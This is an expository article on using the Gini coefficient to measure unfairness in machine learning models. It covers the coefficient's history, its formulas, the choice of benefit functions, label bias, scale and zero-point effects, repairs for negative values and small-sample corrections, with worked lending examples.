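# The Gini coefficient as a measure of unfairness in machine learning

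## The Gini coefficient and how it reached machine learning

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share something, most often income or wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini developed it between 1912 and 1914. National statistical offices, the World Bank and the United Nations now publish it regularly, and Charles, Gherman and Paliza, in *The Gini Index*, call it the most widely accepted inequality measure in the world. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it to measure how unequally models distribute credit scores, hiring decisions, errors and places in search results among people. They often interpret a higher value as a sign of a less fair system, but whether that interpretation is right depends largely on what the number measures.

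### From a curve to a number

According to the HET Website, Max Otto Lorenz, later a statistician at the Interstate Commerce Commission in Washington, was still a graduate student when he published a way of graphing inequality in 1905. The Lorenz curve ranks people from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income held by each fraction of the population, starting with the poorest. If all incomes are equal, the poorest 20% hold 20% of the income, and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. Lorenz himself drew it with the axes swapped. He tried the method on Prussian incomes, where the curves for 1892 and 1901 did not cross and the later year showed more concentration. Pellegrino (2024) recounts in *The Gini coefficient* that Lorenz also made up an example with ten incomes in which two curves do cross.

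In his 1912 book *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, Gini approached the problem through statistics, averaging the differences between all pairs of values to get what he called the mean difference. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, count at least 13 formulations in the book. Between 1869 and 1876, the astronomers Jordan, von Andrae and Helmert had already used the mean difference to study errors of observation. Gini said he learned of their work only after finishing his own, though Pellegrino thinks there is some room for doubt.

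The Gini coefficient compares people with each other rather than with the average. Gini gave his reasons in a 1914 paper, which Giorgi (2005) introduced to English readers in *Reasons for a translation*. When astronomers measure a quantity many times, the average represents a real value, and deviations from it are errors. Incomes have no true value to deviate from, so the sensible question is how much they differ from one another.

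The same paper describes two faults in the Lorenz curve. It gives no single figure for inequality, and when two curves cross, it often doesn't show which population is more unequal. Gini's remedy was the "concentration ratio", which for a large population equals the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal. He and his colleagues then computed it for a wide range of published data. The ratio was 2.5% for the heights of Italian conscripts, 5.9% for the heart rates of 263 Native American men, 46% for Danish incomes and 93% for Danish wealth.

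One of Gini's comparisons shows that the ratio can depend as much on who is counted as on how much they have, which is a caution for every later use of the measure. Among people in the Australian state of Victoria who left a taxable estate, the ratio was 80.5%, well below the 92.7% for Danes with an assessed fortune. When Gini included people without property, counting their wealth as zero, the ratio rose to 92.8% for Victoria and 93.9% for Denmark, and most of the gap disappeared.

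Gini did not present any of this as a measure of injustice. In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton had argued that economists care about incomes mainly for their effect on welfare. Gini replied the next year that Italian methods estimate the inequality of incomes and wealth, not of welfare, and require no assumption about how incomes and wealth affect welfare. Explicitly ethical interpretations became more common only after 1970, when Anthony Atkinson published a paper that linked inequality indices to judgements about social welfare. Interest in the Gini coefficient also grew rapidly then. Pellegrino reports that one bibliography lists hundreds of articles on it up to 1990, about three quarters of them from the 1970s and 1980s.

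### Three formulas for the same quantity

Take n non-negative values with mean μ, and sort them so that x₁ is the smallest and xₙ the largest. The Gini coefficient G is the average absolute difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The double sum runs over every ordered pair, so it counts each pair of people twice and also compares each person with themselves, which adds zero. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the six distinct pairs differ by 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which makes 10, or 20 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² = 16 gives an average difference of 1.25. Dividing that by twice the mean, 2 × 2.5 = 5, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

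Sorting saves most of this work. The value in position i is the larger one in i − 1 pairs and the smaller one in n − i pairs, so across all pairs it enters the sum with a weight of (i − 1) − (n − i) = 2i − n − 1. That gives

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n²μ)

With four values the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The sum is −3 − 2 + 3 + 12 = 10, n²μ is 40, and G is again 0.25. A person's weight depends only on their position in the order, not on how far their value is from the next person's.

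The last formula uses the area B under the Lorenz curve. The triangle under the diagonal has area ½, so the share of it that lies above the curve is

G = 1 − 2B

If four people hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, the total is 10. The bottom quarter of people hold 0.1 of the total, the bottom half 0.3, the bottom three quarters 0.6, and everyone together 1. If these shares are plotted against the fraction of people and joined by straight lines from zero, the area under the lines consists of four slices of 0.0125, 0.05, 0.1125 and 0.2, which add up to 0.375. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice this area, or 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

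Gini's 1914 ratio would give 0.333 here, because he averaged over n(n − 1) pairs, leaving out the comparison of each person with themselves. His collaborator Gaetano Pietra derived the version that uses n² a year later, by calculating the area under a Lorenz curve made of straight segments. Pellegrino identifies Pietra's version as the one in common use today, but Charles and colleagues give both in the same chapter. The difference between them becomes negligible in large populations.

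A single number can rank populations whose Lorenz curves cross, as Gini wanted, but it discards information. The populations 1, 1, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4 both have a Gini of exactly 0.25, although the first has three people level at the bottom and one far ahead, while the second rises in even steps. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person would consider the second more unequal, because that person holds a tenth of the total there, compared with a sixth in the first.

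### What models give to people

A machine learning model is a rule that a program works out from examples. For a bank, the examples might be past borrowers, each with features (income, debts, age) and a label that records whether the person repaid. The program searches for a rule that predicts the labels with few mistakes, and the bank then applies the rule to new applicants.

A classifier is a model that puts each person into a category, here "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a numerical score, such as the estimated chance of repayment, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. A ranking puts people or items in order, as a job site does with candidates, and those near the top get most of the attention. An embedding is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a person or object. Similar faces, words or customers typically have vectors close together, and other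 parts of the system work from the vector instead of the original.

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for such outputs, and most belong to one of two families. Group fairness requires that a chosen rate be equal across demographic groups. If that rate is the acceptance rate, the requirement is called statistical parity. For example, a bank that approves 40% of men must also approve 40% of women. Other versions equalise error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants the bank refuses (the false negative rate) or the share of bad risks it approves (the false positive rate).

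Individual fairness ignores groups and requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this into a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task. M(x) is the classifier's output for x, which is a probability distribution over outcomes because the classifier may use chance, and D is the distance between two such distributions. The condition requires that the outputs differ no more than the people do. With only two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, the left side is the difference between the two people's probabilities of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart in creditworthiness, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62 satisfy the condition, but 0.70 and 0.50 violate it.

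The condition only limits how differently two people may be treated, so a bank that gives every applicant the same chance of a loan satisfies it, however different the applicants are. For a pair at distance 1, it permits any treatment. The condition's effect therefore depends on the distance d, and Dwork and colleagues concede that obtaining d is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

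Their case against relying on statistical parity alone is easier to accept. A firm can satisfy parity by interviewing the expected share of minority candidates, even if it invites the weaker ones. They also showed that their individual condition guarantees near-equal rates for two groups only if the groups consist of similar people, as measured by d. Where the groups differ, a designer who insists on equal rates has to relax the condition for some pairs of people.

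### From "is it fair?" to "how unfair is it?"

Each of these definitions is a condition that a model either meets or fails, so they give little help in choosing between two models that both fail. That is the usual situation, because several fairness conditions often cannot hold at once. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) starts from this problem. Its example has ten people in three groups and two classifiers, C1 and C2. C1 approves half of each group, so it meets statistical parity, but it gets three of its four decisions about the second group wrong. C2 has unequal acceptance rates and unequal error rates across groups. Overall, C1 refuses two of the five deserving people and accepts two of the five undeserving ones, while C2 makes three errors of each kind.

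Researchers usually measured unfairness by subtracting one group's rate from another's. In slides for a talk on the work, Speicher and colleagues ask what happens to that difference when there are more than two groups, when the groups have very different sizes, or when the outcome is not a simple yes or no. They borrowed their own approach from economics. They assigned each person a benefit, a non-negative number for how good the decision is for that person, and computed an inequality index over the benefits as if they were incomes. With benefits of 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for an undeserved approval, their index is 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2. They used a generalised entropy index rather than the Gini coefficient, but the Gini ranks the two classifiers in the same order, at 0.32 and 0.42.

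Much of the attraction was that economists had also spent decades working out how such an index should behave. For example, it should not change when two people swap their amounts, and it should fall when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one. Speicher and colleagues argue that a measure of unfairness should behave in the same way. That is plausible for incomes but needs more care for decisions, because swapping the outcomes of a reliable borrower and an unreliable one affects fairness. The argument works only if the benefits already take account of what each person deserves, as they do in this example.

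### Two other quantities called Gini

Machine learning has two more quantities with Gini's name, and neither measures inequality of treatment.

Gini impurity is used to build decision trees, which are classifiers made up of a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount. The program that builds the tree looks for questions that leave each branch with examples of mostly one label. To measure how mixed a branch is, it can compute 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of one label in the branch. This is the chance that two random draws from the branch, with replacement, have different labels. A branch with five borrowers who repaid and five who defaulted has an impurity of 0.5. With nine and one it is 0.18, and with a single label it is 0. The subject, at least, goes back to the same book, whose second half deals with the variability of categories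 instead of amounts. In *Gini on Mutability*, Ceriani and Verme (2024) published an abridged version of that half, the first in English, and found that it predates the later literature by almost 40 years.

In credit scoring, "the Gini" usually means 2·AUC − 1. AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct approvals against wrongful ones at every cut-off. It equals the chance that a random borrower who repaid has a higher score than a random borrower who defaulted, with ties counting half. The Gini is 0 when the scores carry no information (an AUC of 0.5) and 1 when they separate the two kinds of borrower perfectly. A bank wants this Gini to be high, whereas a high Gini is bad when it measures unfairness, so it helps to check which one a report on a credit model uses.

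A small example shows how the three measures differ. Four borrowers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two with the lower scores defaulted and the other two repaid. The Gini coefficient of the scores is 0.25, the Gini impurity of the labels is 0.5, and the credit-scoring Gini is 1. If the top score rises from 4 to 100, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.70 and the other two measures do not change.

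## Choosing the quantity whose inequality is measured

Calculating a Gini coefficient requires a number for each person. Income is already a number, but a loan decision is not, so an analyst must first assign each applicant a number for how much the bank's decision benefits them. The rule for assigning these numbers is called the benefit function, and the meaning of the resulting Gini coefficient depends mostly on it.

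Even for plain amounts, the Gini can be computed on the amounts themselves or on the amounts relative to need. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) sets up a formal model that requires users to state how much each resource is worth before computing a Gini. In one of its examples, six people apply for a subsidy: two need 10 units, two need 20 and two need 30. If each person gets what they need, the Gini of the amounts is 0.22. If everyone gets 20, it is 0, although two people get less than they need. Dividing each amount by the person's need reverses the order, with a Gini of 0 for the first distribution and 0.24 for the second.

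### Four outcomes, four numbers

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes: correct approval, correct refusal, wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. A benefit function for such decisions therefore needs only four numbers, one for each outcome. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) does not fix these numbers, but uses positive values for benefits and negative ones for harms. Speicher and colleagues had earlier shown that particular choices of the numbers recover several existing notions of fairness. A dash in the table means that the function excludes people with that outcome.

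| What should be equal | Correct approval | Correct refusal | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (statistical parity) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| False negative rate | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Outcome compared with what the person deserves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

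Every row except the last describes a form of group fairness. For these rows, Speicher and colleagues average the benefits within each group and measure the inequality of those averages. In the first row, for example, a group's average benefit is its acceptance rate, so inequality is 0 exactly when all groups have the same rate. In the last row, their proposal for individuals, they compare people's benefits directly.

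The benefit values also depend on whose point of view they represent. Speicher and colleagues give the example of a court predicting which defendants are likely to reoffend. A defendant prefers a low-risk label whether or not it is accurate, which suggests a benefit of 1 for every such label. Society would rather have accurate labels, and may consider it worse to release a dangerous person than to hold a harmless one. Speicher and colleagues leave this choice to whoever knows the task. Formally, they require only that no benefit is negative and at least one is positive.

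### The ten-person example

For individuals, they use the formula

benefit = prediction − true label + 1

where 1 is the good outcome (a loan, or having earned one) and 0 is the bad one. These are the labels for their ten people and two classifiers, with the benefits that follow.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
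| C1 prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under C1, two people have a benefit of 0, six have 1 and two have 2, so the mean is 1. There are 24 pairs that differ by 1 and four that differ by 2, which makes 32, or 64 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2n²μ = 200 gives a Gini of 0.32. Under C2, three people have 0, four have 1 and three have 2. The differences add up to 42, or 84 counted twice, and the Gini is 0.42. (One of the authors' diagrams swaps the 0s and 2s for C1. The Gini comes out the same because C1 makes two errors of each kind.)

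A general formula shows what drives these values. If a share f of people suffer a wrongful refusal and a share w receive a wrongful approval, then

G = [f(1 − f) + w(1 − w)] / (1 + w − f)

When the two kinds of error are equally common, as they are for both classifiers, the denominator is 1 and the Gini depends only on the number of mistakes. Otherwise, the two kinds affect the Gini differently. If 20% of people are wrongly refused and there are no other errors, the Gini is 0.20. If 20% are wrongly approved instead, it is 0.13, because wrongful approvals raise the mean benefit.

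This benefit function therefore favours generous classifiers, sometimes even very inaccurate ones. Suppose a bank has no way to tell its applicants apart, and only 10% of them would repay. If it refuses everyone, it is right about 90% of them and the Gini is 0.10. If it approves everyone, it is wrong about 90%, yet the Gini falls to 0.05. Speicher and colleagues prove that in a case like this, approving everyone also minimises unfairness as measured by their own index. They saw the same tendency in real data on incomes and reoffending. As they made ordinary classifiers refuse more people, accuracy first rose and then fell, but measured unfairness kept rising.

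### Yes-or-no benefits measure scarcity

A simpler benefit function is the prediction itself, regardless of the true label, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. C1 and C2 each approve five people, so both have a Gini of 0.5 under this function.

This is no coincidence. Suppose k of n people have a benefit of 1 and the rest have 0. Only pairs with one person of each kind differ, and each of those differs by 1. There are k(n − k) such pairs, which the double sum counts twice. The mean is k/n, so

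G = 2k(n − k) / (2n² · k/n) = (n − k)/n = 1 − k/n

If the quantity measured is whether each applicant gets a loan (1 if yes, 0 if no), the Gini is 1 minus the acceptance rate. It is undefined if nobody gets a loan, because the mean is then 0. The Gini therefore depends only on how many applicants get loans, not on which ones. With ten applicants, a lottery that hands out nine loans at random has a Gini of 0.1, while a model that approves exactly the five who would repay has a Gini of 0.5.

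The proof covers every row of the first table that uses only 0 and 1. Over individuals, the Gini for accuracy equals the error rate, which is 0.4 for C1 and 0.6 for C2, and the Gini for the false negative rate equals the false negative rate. The Gini adds no information in these cases, but it can when computed over group averages. If each person is assigned their group's acceptance rate, C1 has a Gini of 0, because it approves half of every group, while C2 has a Gini of 0.24.

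### Is an undeserved loan a benefit?

Speicher and colleagues give wrongful approval the highest benefit of the four outcomes. That makes sense for a defendant who goes free, but it is doubtful for a borrower who can't repay. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, use different values in a lending example. For the applicant, a loan that is repaid is worth +10, a loan that ends in default −5, a correct refusal 0, and a wrongful refusal −1, since the applicant can try another bank. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also uses −5 for default.

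Two papers give some support to that ordering. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) points out that a refusal may lower a person's credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) treats false positives as the error to worry about in lending, though it allows that it will be a different error elsewhere. However, *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) applies the prediction − label + 1 formula to credit, where the formula counts a loan that ends in default as the best result for the borrower.

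The disagreement can change which of two banks looks fairer. Suppose five of ten applicants would repay. A lenient bank approves all five, plus two who will default. A strict bank approves only three applicants, all of whom would repay. With the Speicher benefits, the lenient bank has the lower Gini, 0.13 against 0.20. With the Hertweck values, raised by 5 so that none is negative, the strict bank has the lower Gini, 0.29 against 0.37. Adding a larger constant changes the Ginis but not their order.

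Without adding a constant to the benefits, the Gini coefficient can exceed 1, which is supposed to be its maximum. On the original Hertweck values, it is 1.66 for C1 and 13.4 for C2, because the harms bring the mean benefit close to zero and the formula divides by the mean.

Hertweck and colleagues avoid part of the problem by limiting which people are compared. In their example, the people affected agree that only applicants who would repay have a claim to a loan, so the comparison excludes everyone else. By that comparison, only the lenient bank treats all five equally, whatever value is assigned to a default.

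Benefits may also differ between people with the same outcome. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, note that a refusal can harm a qualified applicant more if they have few other options. They tested this kind of difference on German credit data by assigning women a larger benefit than men from a repaid loan. The general pattern of trade-offs between the bank's profit and fairness to applicants did not change. This gives some reassurance about modest errors in the assigned benefits, but ranking an outcome worst instead of best is a much larger change.

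### Raw scores

Many classifiers compute a score before they make a decision. Taking the Gini coefficient of these scores instead of the decisions penalises a model for being informative.

Consider a well-calibrated model, meaning that of the people who score 0.7, 70% repay. Pick two people at random from a large population, with scores p and q. The chance that the first repays and the second defaults is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is q(1 − p). The difference between these is p − q. So the gap between two scores is exactly how much likelier the scores are to put a repayer above a defaulter than the other way round. If a share π of people repay, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2π(1 − π), and among those pairs the excess of correct orderings over wrong ones is 2·AUC − 1. The average gap between scores is therefore 2π(1 − π)(2·AUC − 1). Dividing by twice the mean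 score, 2π, gives

G = (1 − π)(2·AUC − 1)

For calibrated scores, the Gini coefficient equals the credit-scoring Gini multiplied by the share of people who do not have the predicted outcome. If that share is fixed, neither measure can be lowered without lowering the other.

Medical researchers use the same connection but treat a higher Gini as a sign of a better model. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, divide the Gini of predicted disease risks by the value an error-free model would have, which removes the factor 1 − π. In their simulations, adding an informative marker to a baseline model raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.841 and the rescaled Gini from 0.644 to 0.683, which they count as an improvement. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* corrects earlier work that left the factor in and treated the area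 from a Lorenz-type curve of risks as the AUC. By the formula above, the two are nearly equal only when the disease is rare.

The next table compares three calibrated models for a population in which 80% of borrowers repay.

| Scores for repayment | AUC | Gini of repayment scores | Gini of default scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half get 0.95, half get 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
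| 1 for those who will repay, 0 for the rest | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A low Gini of scores does not show that a model is fair, because a score is an estimate rather than a benefit. By that measure, an uninformative model that gives everyone the same score would be the fairest and a perfect model the least fair. If a bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.80, applicants at 0.85 and 0.99 get the same loan, and the gap between their scores harms neither of them. If the score also sets the interest rate or the credit limit, it does affect what people get, but then the rate or the limit is a better basis for measuring the benefit.

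### When a high value is bad for the person

The last column of that table shows that the Gini also depends on whether the good or the bad outcome is measured. A model that gives someone a 95% chance of repaying also gives them a 5% chance of defaulting, so the repayment and default columns describe the same predictions. The gaps between people are identical, but the mean falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the Gini of the middle model rises from 0.09 to 0.38. Similarly, a bank that approves 90% of applicants has a Gini of 0.1 if approval counts as 1, but 0.9 if refusal does. By the second measure, each additional approval makes the bank look more unfair.

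A Gini of harms still describes how concentrated a burden is. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* uses it this way, to summarise how much inherited risk varies from person to person. There the Gini describes a population, and no decision-maker could have distributed the risk differently. When the Gini is used to measure unfairness in a model, it is safer to define the output so that 1 is the good outcome, as Speicher and colleagues do when they make "low risk" the positive label for defendants. This makes higher values better, but the size of the Gini still depends on where zero is set.

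Some studies allow the measured quantity to be either success or error. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. *FedGA* (2025) measures fairness by the Gini coefficient of the clients' performance, which "can be either accuracy or loss". Suppose the model is right 98% of the time for one client and 90% for another. The Gini coefficient of their accuracies is 0.02, but that of their error rates is 0.33.

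The choice is harder for police patrols, because the same patrol can help one person and harm another. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under three allocation methods and eight settings. They computed one Gini over the number of officers in each neighbourhood and another over the ratio of officers to crimes. On both measures, the predictive system PredPol had the lowest Gini in six of the eight settings, and a simpler method based on the past month's crimes had the highest in all eight. The researchers treat a lower Gini as fairer, but they also describe police presence as often reassuring in White neighbourhoods and a source of fear and anxiety in Black ones. If so, an equal number of officers is not an equal benefit. Dividing by crime adjusts for need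 but not for whether patrols help or harm residents, so these results are best read as showing how evenly each method spreads officers.

*GLOCALFAIR* (2024) uses a quantity even further removed from anything a person receives. It takes the Gini coefficient of a model's internal weights as a proxy for group fairness in federated learning. In a test on face images, clients whose models had more unequal weights also had larger gaps between groups. That correlation may make the coefficient a useful warning sign, at least on similar data, but it doesn't measure inequality in what people receive.

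### What if the true labels are wrong?

Six of the seven rows in the first table depend on a true label. Speicher and colleagues explicitly assume that the label in the data is what the person deserves, but in practice it is what somebody recorded. A bank has no label for the applicants it refused, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

In the best-known case, a commercial tool in American health care selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a proxy for how ill they were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that Obermeyer and colleagues found Black patients were less likely to be selected than equally needy White patients, because unequal access to care had kept Black patients' costs lower. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the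 tool predicted costs equally well for both groups. A benefit function that took cost as the true label would not have revealed this disparity. A model that reproduces a biased record perfectly gives everyone a benefit of 1 and has a Gini of 0.

A few wrong labels can also reverse a comparison. Suppose persons 2 and 3 in the ten-person example are labeled undeserving but would have repaid. C1 refuses both and C2 approves both. Correcting their labels raises C1's Gini from 0.32 to 0.50 and lowers C2's from 0.42 to 0.375, so C2 becomes the fairer of the two.

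Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels suggest that this is a practical danger. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a "biased ruler effect" in models that outline parts of an image. As the corruption of a set of face images increased from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between two groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled some deserving members of a disadvantaged group as undeserving, and found that this damaged fairness much more than having too few of them in the data. Neither study used the Gini, but any measure that relies on the same labels has the same weakness.

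One response is to find a better label. In the health care case, a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity. The bias-detection study mentioned above concluded that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as the outcome to predict. However, statistical checks alone may not prompt anyone to look for a better label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost, which is easy to measure reliably, would have passed a conventional validity test, and that the mistake was using it as a proxy for need.

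When no better label exists, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes basing predictions on criteria that experts have written down. An auditor could use similar criteria to decide what each person deserves, although the experts may have biases of their own. Another option is to drop the label and count approvals, but then the Gini across individuals again measures only how scarce approvals are. A more modest step is to recompute the Gini after changing the most doubtful labels. In the ten-person example, correcting only person 2's doubtful label erases C1's lead and leaves the classifiers tied at 0.41.

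## Scale, range and normalisation

Even when every person has a suitable benefit, the Gini coefficient depends on where the scale's zero lies, how many people there are and which version of the formula the analyst uses, as well as on how unequal the benefits are. In recommendation lists, it also depends on how many places are available. The unit of measurement makes no difference.

### Multiplying and adding

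Multiply every value by the same positive number c. Each difference |xᵢ − xⱼ| becomes c times as large, and so does the mean, so c cancels:

G(cx) = c Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² · cμ) = G(x)

The Gini coefficient is scale invariant, meaning that it stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same positive number. Credit limits therefore have the same Gini in euros as in cents, and error rates have the same Gini as fractions or percentages. Scale invariance also means that the Gini does not measure the absolute size of a gap. Loans of €1,000 and €3,000 have a Gini of 0.25, and so do loans of €100,000 and €300,000.

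Adding a constant c is different. The differences stay the same but the mean changes, so

G(x + c) = G(x) · μ / (μ + c)

If the two smaller borrowers each get €1,000 more, their Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.17. This fall is reasonable for money, because an equal gift narrows the relative gap between them. For many model outputs, though, adding a constant only moves the zero point, which is set by convention.

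Accuracy and error are a common example. Since an error rate is 1 minus an accuracy, switching from one to the other changes only the mean, from μ to 1 − μ:

G(1 − x) = G(x) · μ / (1 − μ)

For the two federated learning clients from the previous section, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.98, the factor is 0.94/0.06, which raises the Gini from 0.021 to 0.333.

The two versions can move in opposite directions. If both clients gain one percentage point of accuracy, the Gini of the accuracies falls very slightly, but the Gini of the error rates rises from 0.333 to 0.40 because the first client now makes nine times as many errors as the second, up from five.

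When a model is good, a low Gini of accuracies is weak evidence of equal treatment. If every client has an accuracy of at least 0.90, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.026. The Gini of error rates has no such ceiling, and it measures how unevenly errors are distributed, which is usually the concern. However, it becomes very sensitive when errors are rare.

### Probabilities and logits

Many classifiers compute a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), before they compute the probability p. The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. The Gini of a set of logits is largely unrelated to the Gini of the corresponding probabilities, even though the logits and probabilities carry the same information.

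Four applicants with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a Gini of 0.10, but the Gini of their logits is 0.44. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the Gini is 0.175, but the logits add up to zero, so their Gini is undefined. If the top probability rises from 0.70 to 0.71, the Gini of the logits is about 31.

A further problem arises with classifiers that have several categories, which usually compute one logit per category and turn these into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the same predictions are compatible with almost any Gini coefficient of the logits. The coefficient needs a quantity with a meaningful zero, such as a sum of money or a number of errors. A probability also has a meaningful zero, but the analyst still has to choose whether to measure the probability of the good outcome or the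 bad one.

### When some benefits are negative

Like logits, the coordinates of an embedding can be negative, although its length cannot. A benefit function that counts harms can also be negative. The ten-person example gave Gini coefficients far above 1 with the lending values of Hertweck and colleagues.

Economists have the same difficulty with business losses and debts. De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019) reviewed the published corrections in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*. The two simplest are to replace negative values with zero, as the OECD suggests, and to drop people with negative values. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a third in 1982, which Berrebi and Silber completed. Negative values push the start of the Lorenz curve below the horizontal axis, and this correction adds the area there to the denominator so that the result can't exceed 1.

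Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, proposed a fourth. They divide by the largest value the Gini could have if the total gains P and the total losses N stayed the same. It reaches that value when one person has all the gains, another has all the losses and everyone else has zero. The repaired coefficient is

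G × (P − N) / (P + N)

The next table shows each repair applied to C1 and C2 with the Hertweck lending values. The averages are over n(n − 1) pairs, as in De Battisti and colleagues, so the unrepaired values are slightly higher than in the previous section.

| Method | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.84 | 14.89 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| People with negative values dropped | 0.60 | 0.67 |
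| Chen, Tsaur and Rhai, as completed | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Raffinetti and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The last repair reverses the order because C2 causes more total harm, which enlarges the denominator. Setting harms to zero keeps the order, but it scores a default the same as a correct refusal, which defeats the purpose of assigning a negative number. Dropping people with negative values is worse, because it removes everyone the model has harmed.

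The choice also matters with real data. De Battisti and colleagues used an Italian survey of household financial gains, in which 4.6% of households had negative values in 1987 and 8.6% in 2014. The ordinary Gini rose from 0.88 to 3.38, but with negative values set to zero it rose only from 0.73 to 0.84. Setting them to zero kept 90% of the total differences between households in 1987 but only 60% in 2014, so the two years were no longer comparable. In 2016 losses exceeded gains, so the mean was negative and the third repair could not be computed.

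The third repair also reaches its maximum too easily. De Battisti and colleagues list five different distributions that all score exactly 1. They recommend dropping negative values if they make up less than 1% of the data, setting them to zero between 1% and 5%, and above 5% using the repair of Raffinetti and colleagues alongside the ordinary Gini. They base these cut-offs on experience rather than a proof. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2017) also argue for keeping negative incomes, after their simulations showed that removing them could change the estimated inequality.

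However, the recommended repair can violate the transfer principle, which says that moving benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person should lower an index. If the Italian households with the smallest gains in 2014 had given them up to cancel other households' losses, the repaired coefficient would have risen from 0.88 to 0.99. For model outputs, it is safer to choose a benefit function with a natural zero and no negative values. Where harms are essential to the question, an analyst can report the average absolute difference without normalising it, which doesn't require a positive mean.

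### Small numbers of people or groups

The Gini is highest when one of n people has everything. By the formula for yes-or-no benefits, it is then 1 − 1/n, so the maximum is 0.5 for two people and 0.9 for ten, and approaches 1 only in a large population. The small-sample correction multiplies the Gini by n/(n − 1), which gives Gini's 1914 version, averaged over n(n − 1) pairs, and makes the maximum 1 for any n.

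Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, gives a statistical reason to correct the Gini for small populations. For incomes drawn from any of three common distributions, the uncorrected Gini of a small population tends to be too low. This distorts comparisons between subsamples of different sizes. Deltas argues that it has often misled economists about trends in the concentration of industries, which may contain only a few firms.

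With the correction, the Gini coefficient changes when a population is copied, even though each person's share relative to the mean stays the same. The values 1 and 3 have an uncorrected Gini of 0.25, and so do 1, 1, 3 and 3, which are the same population copied once. The corrected values are 0.5 and 0.333, so copying everyone appears to reduce inequality by a third.

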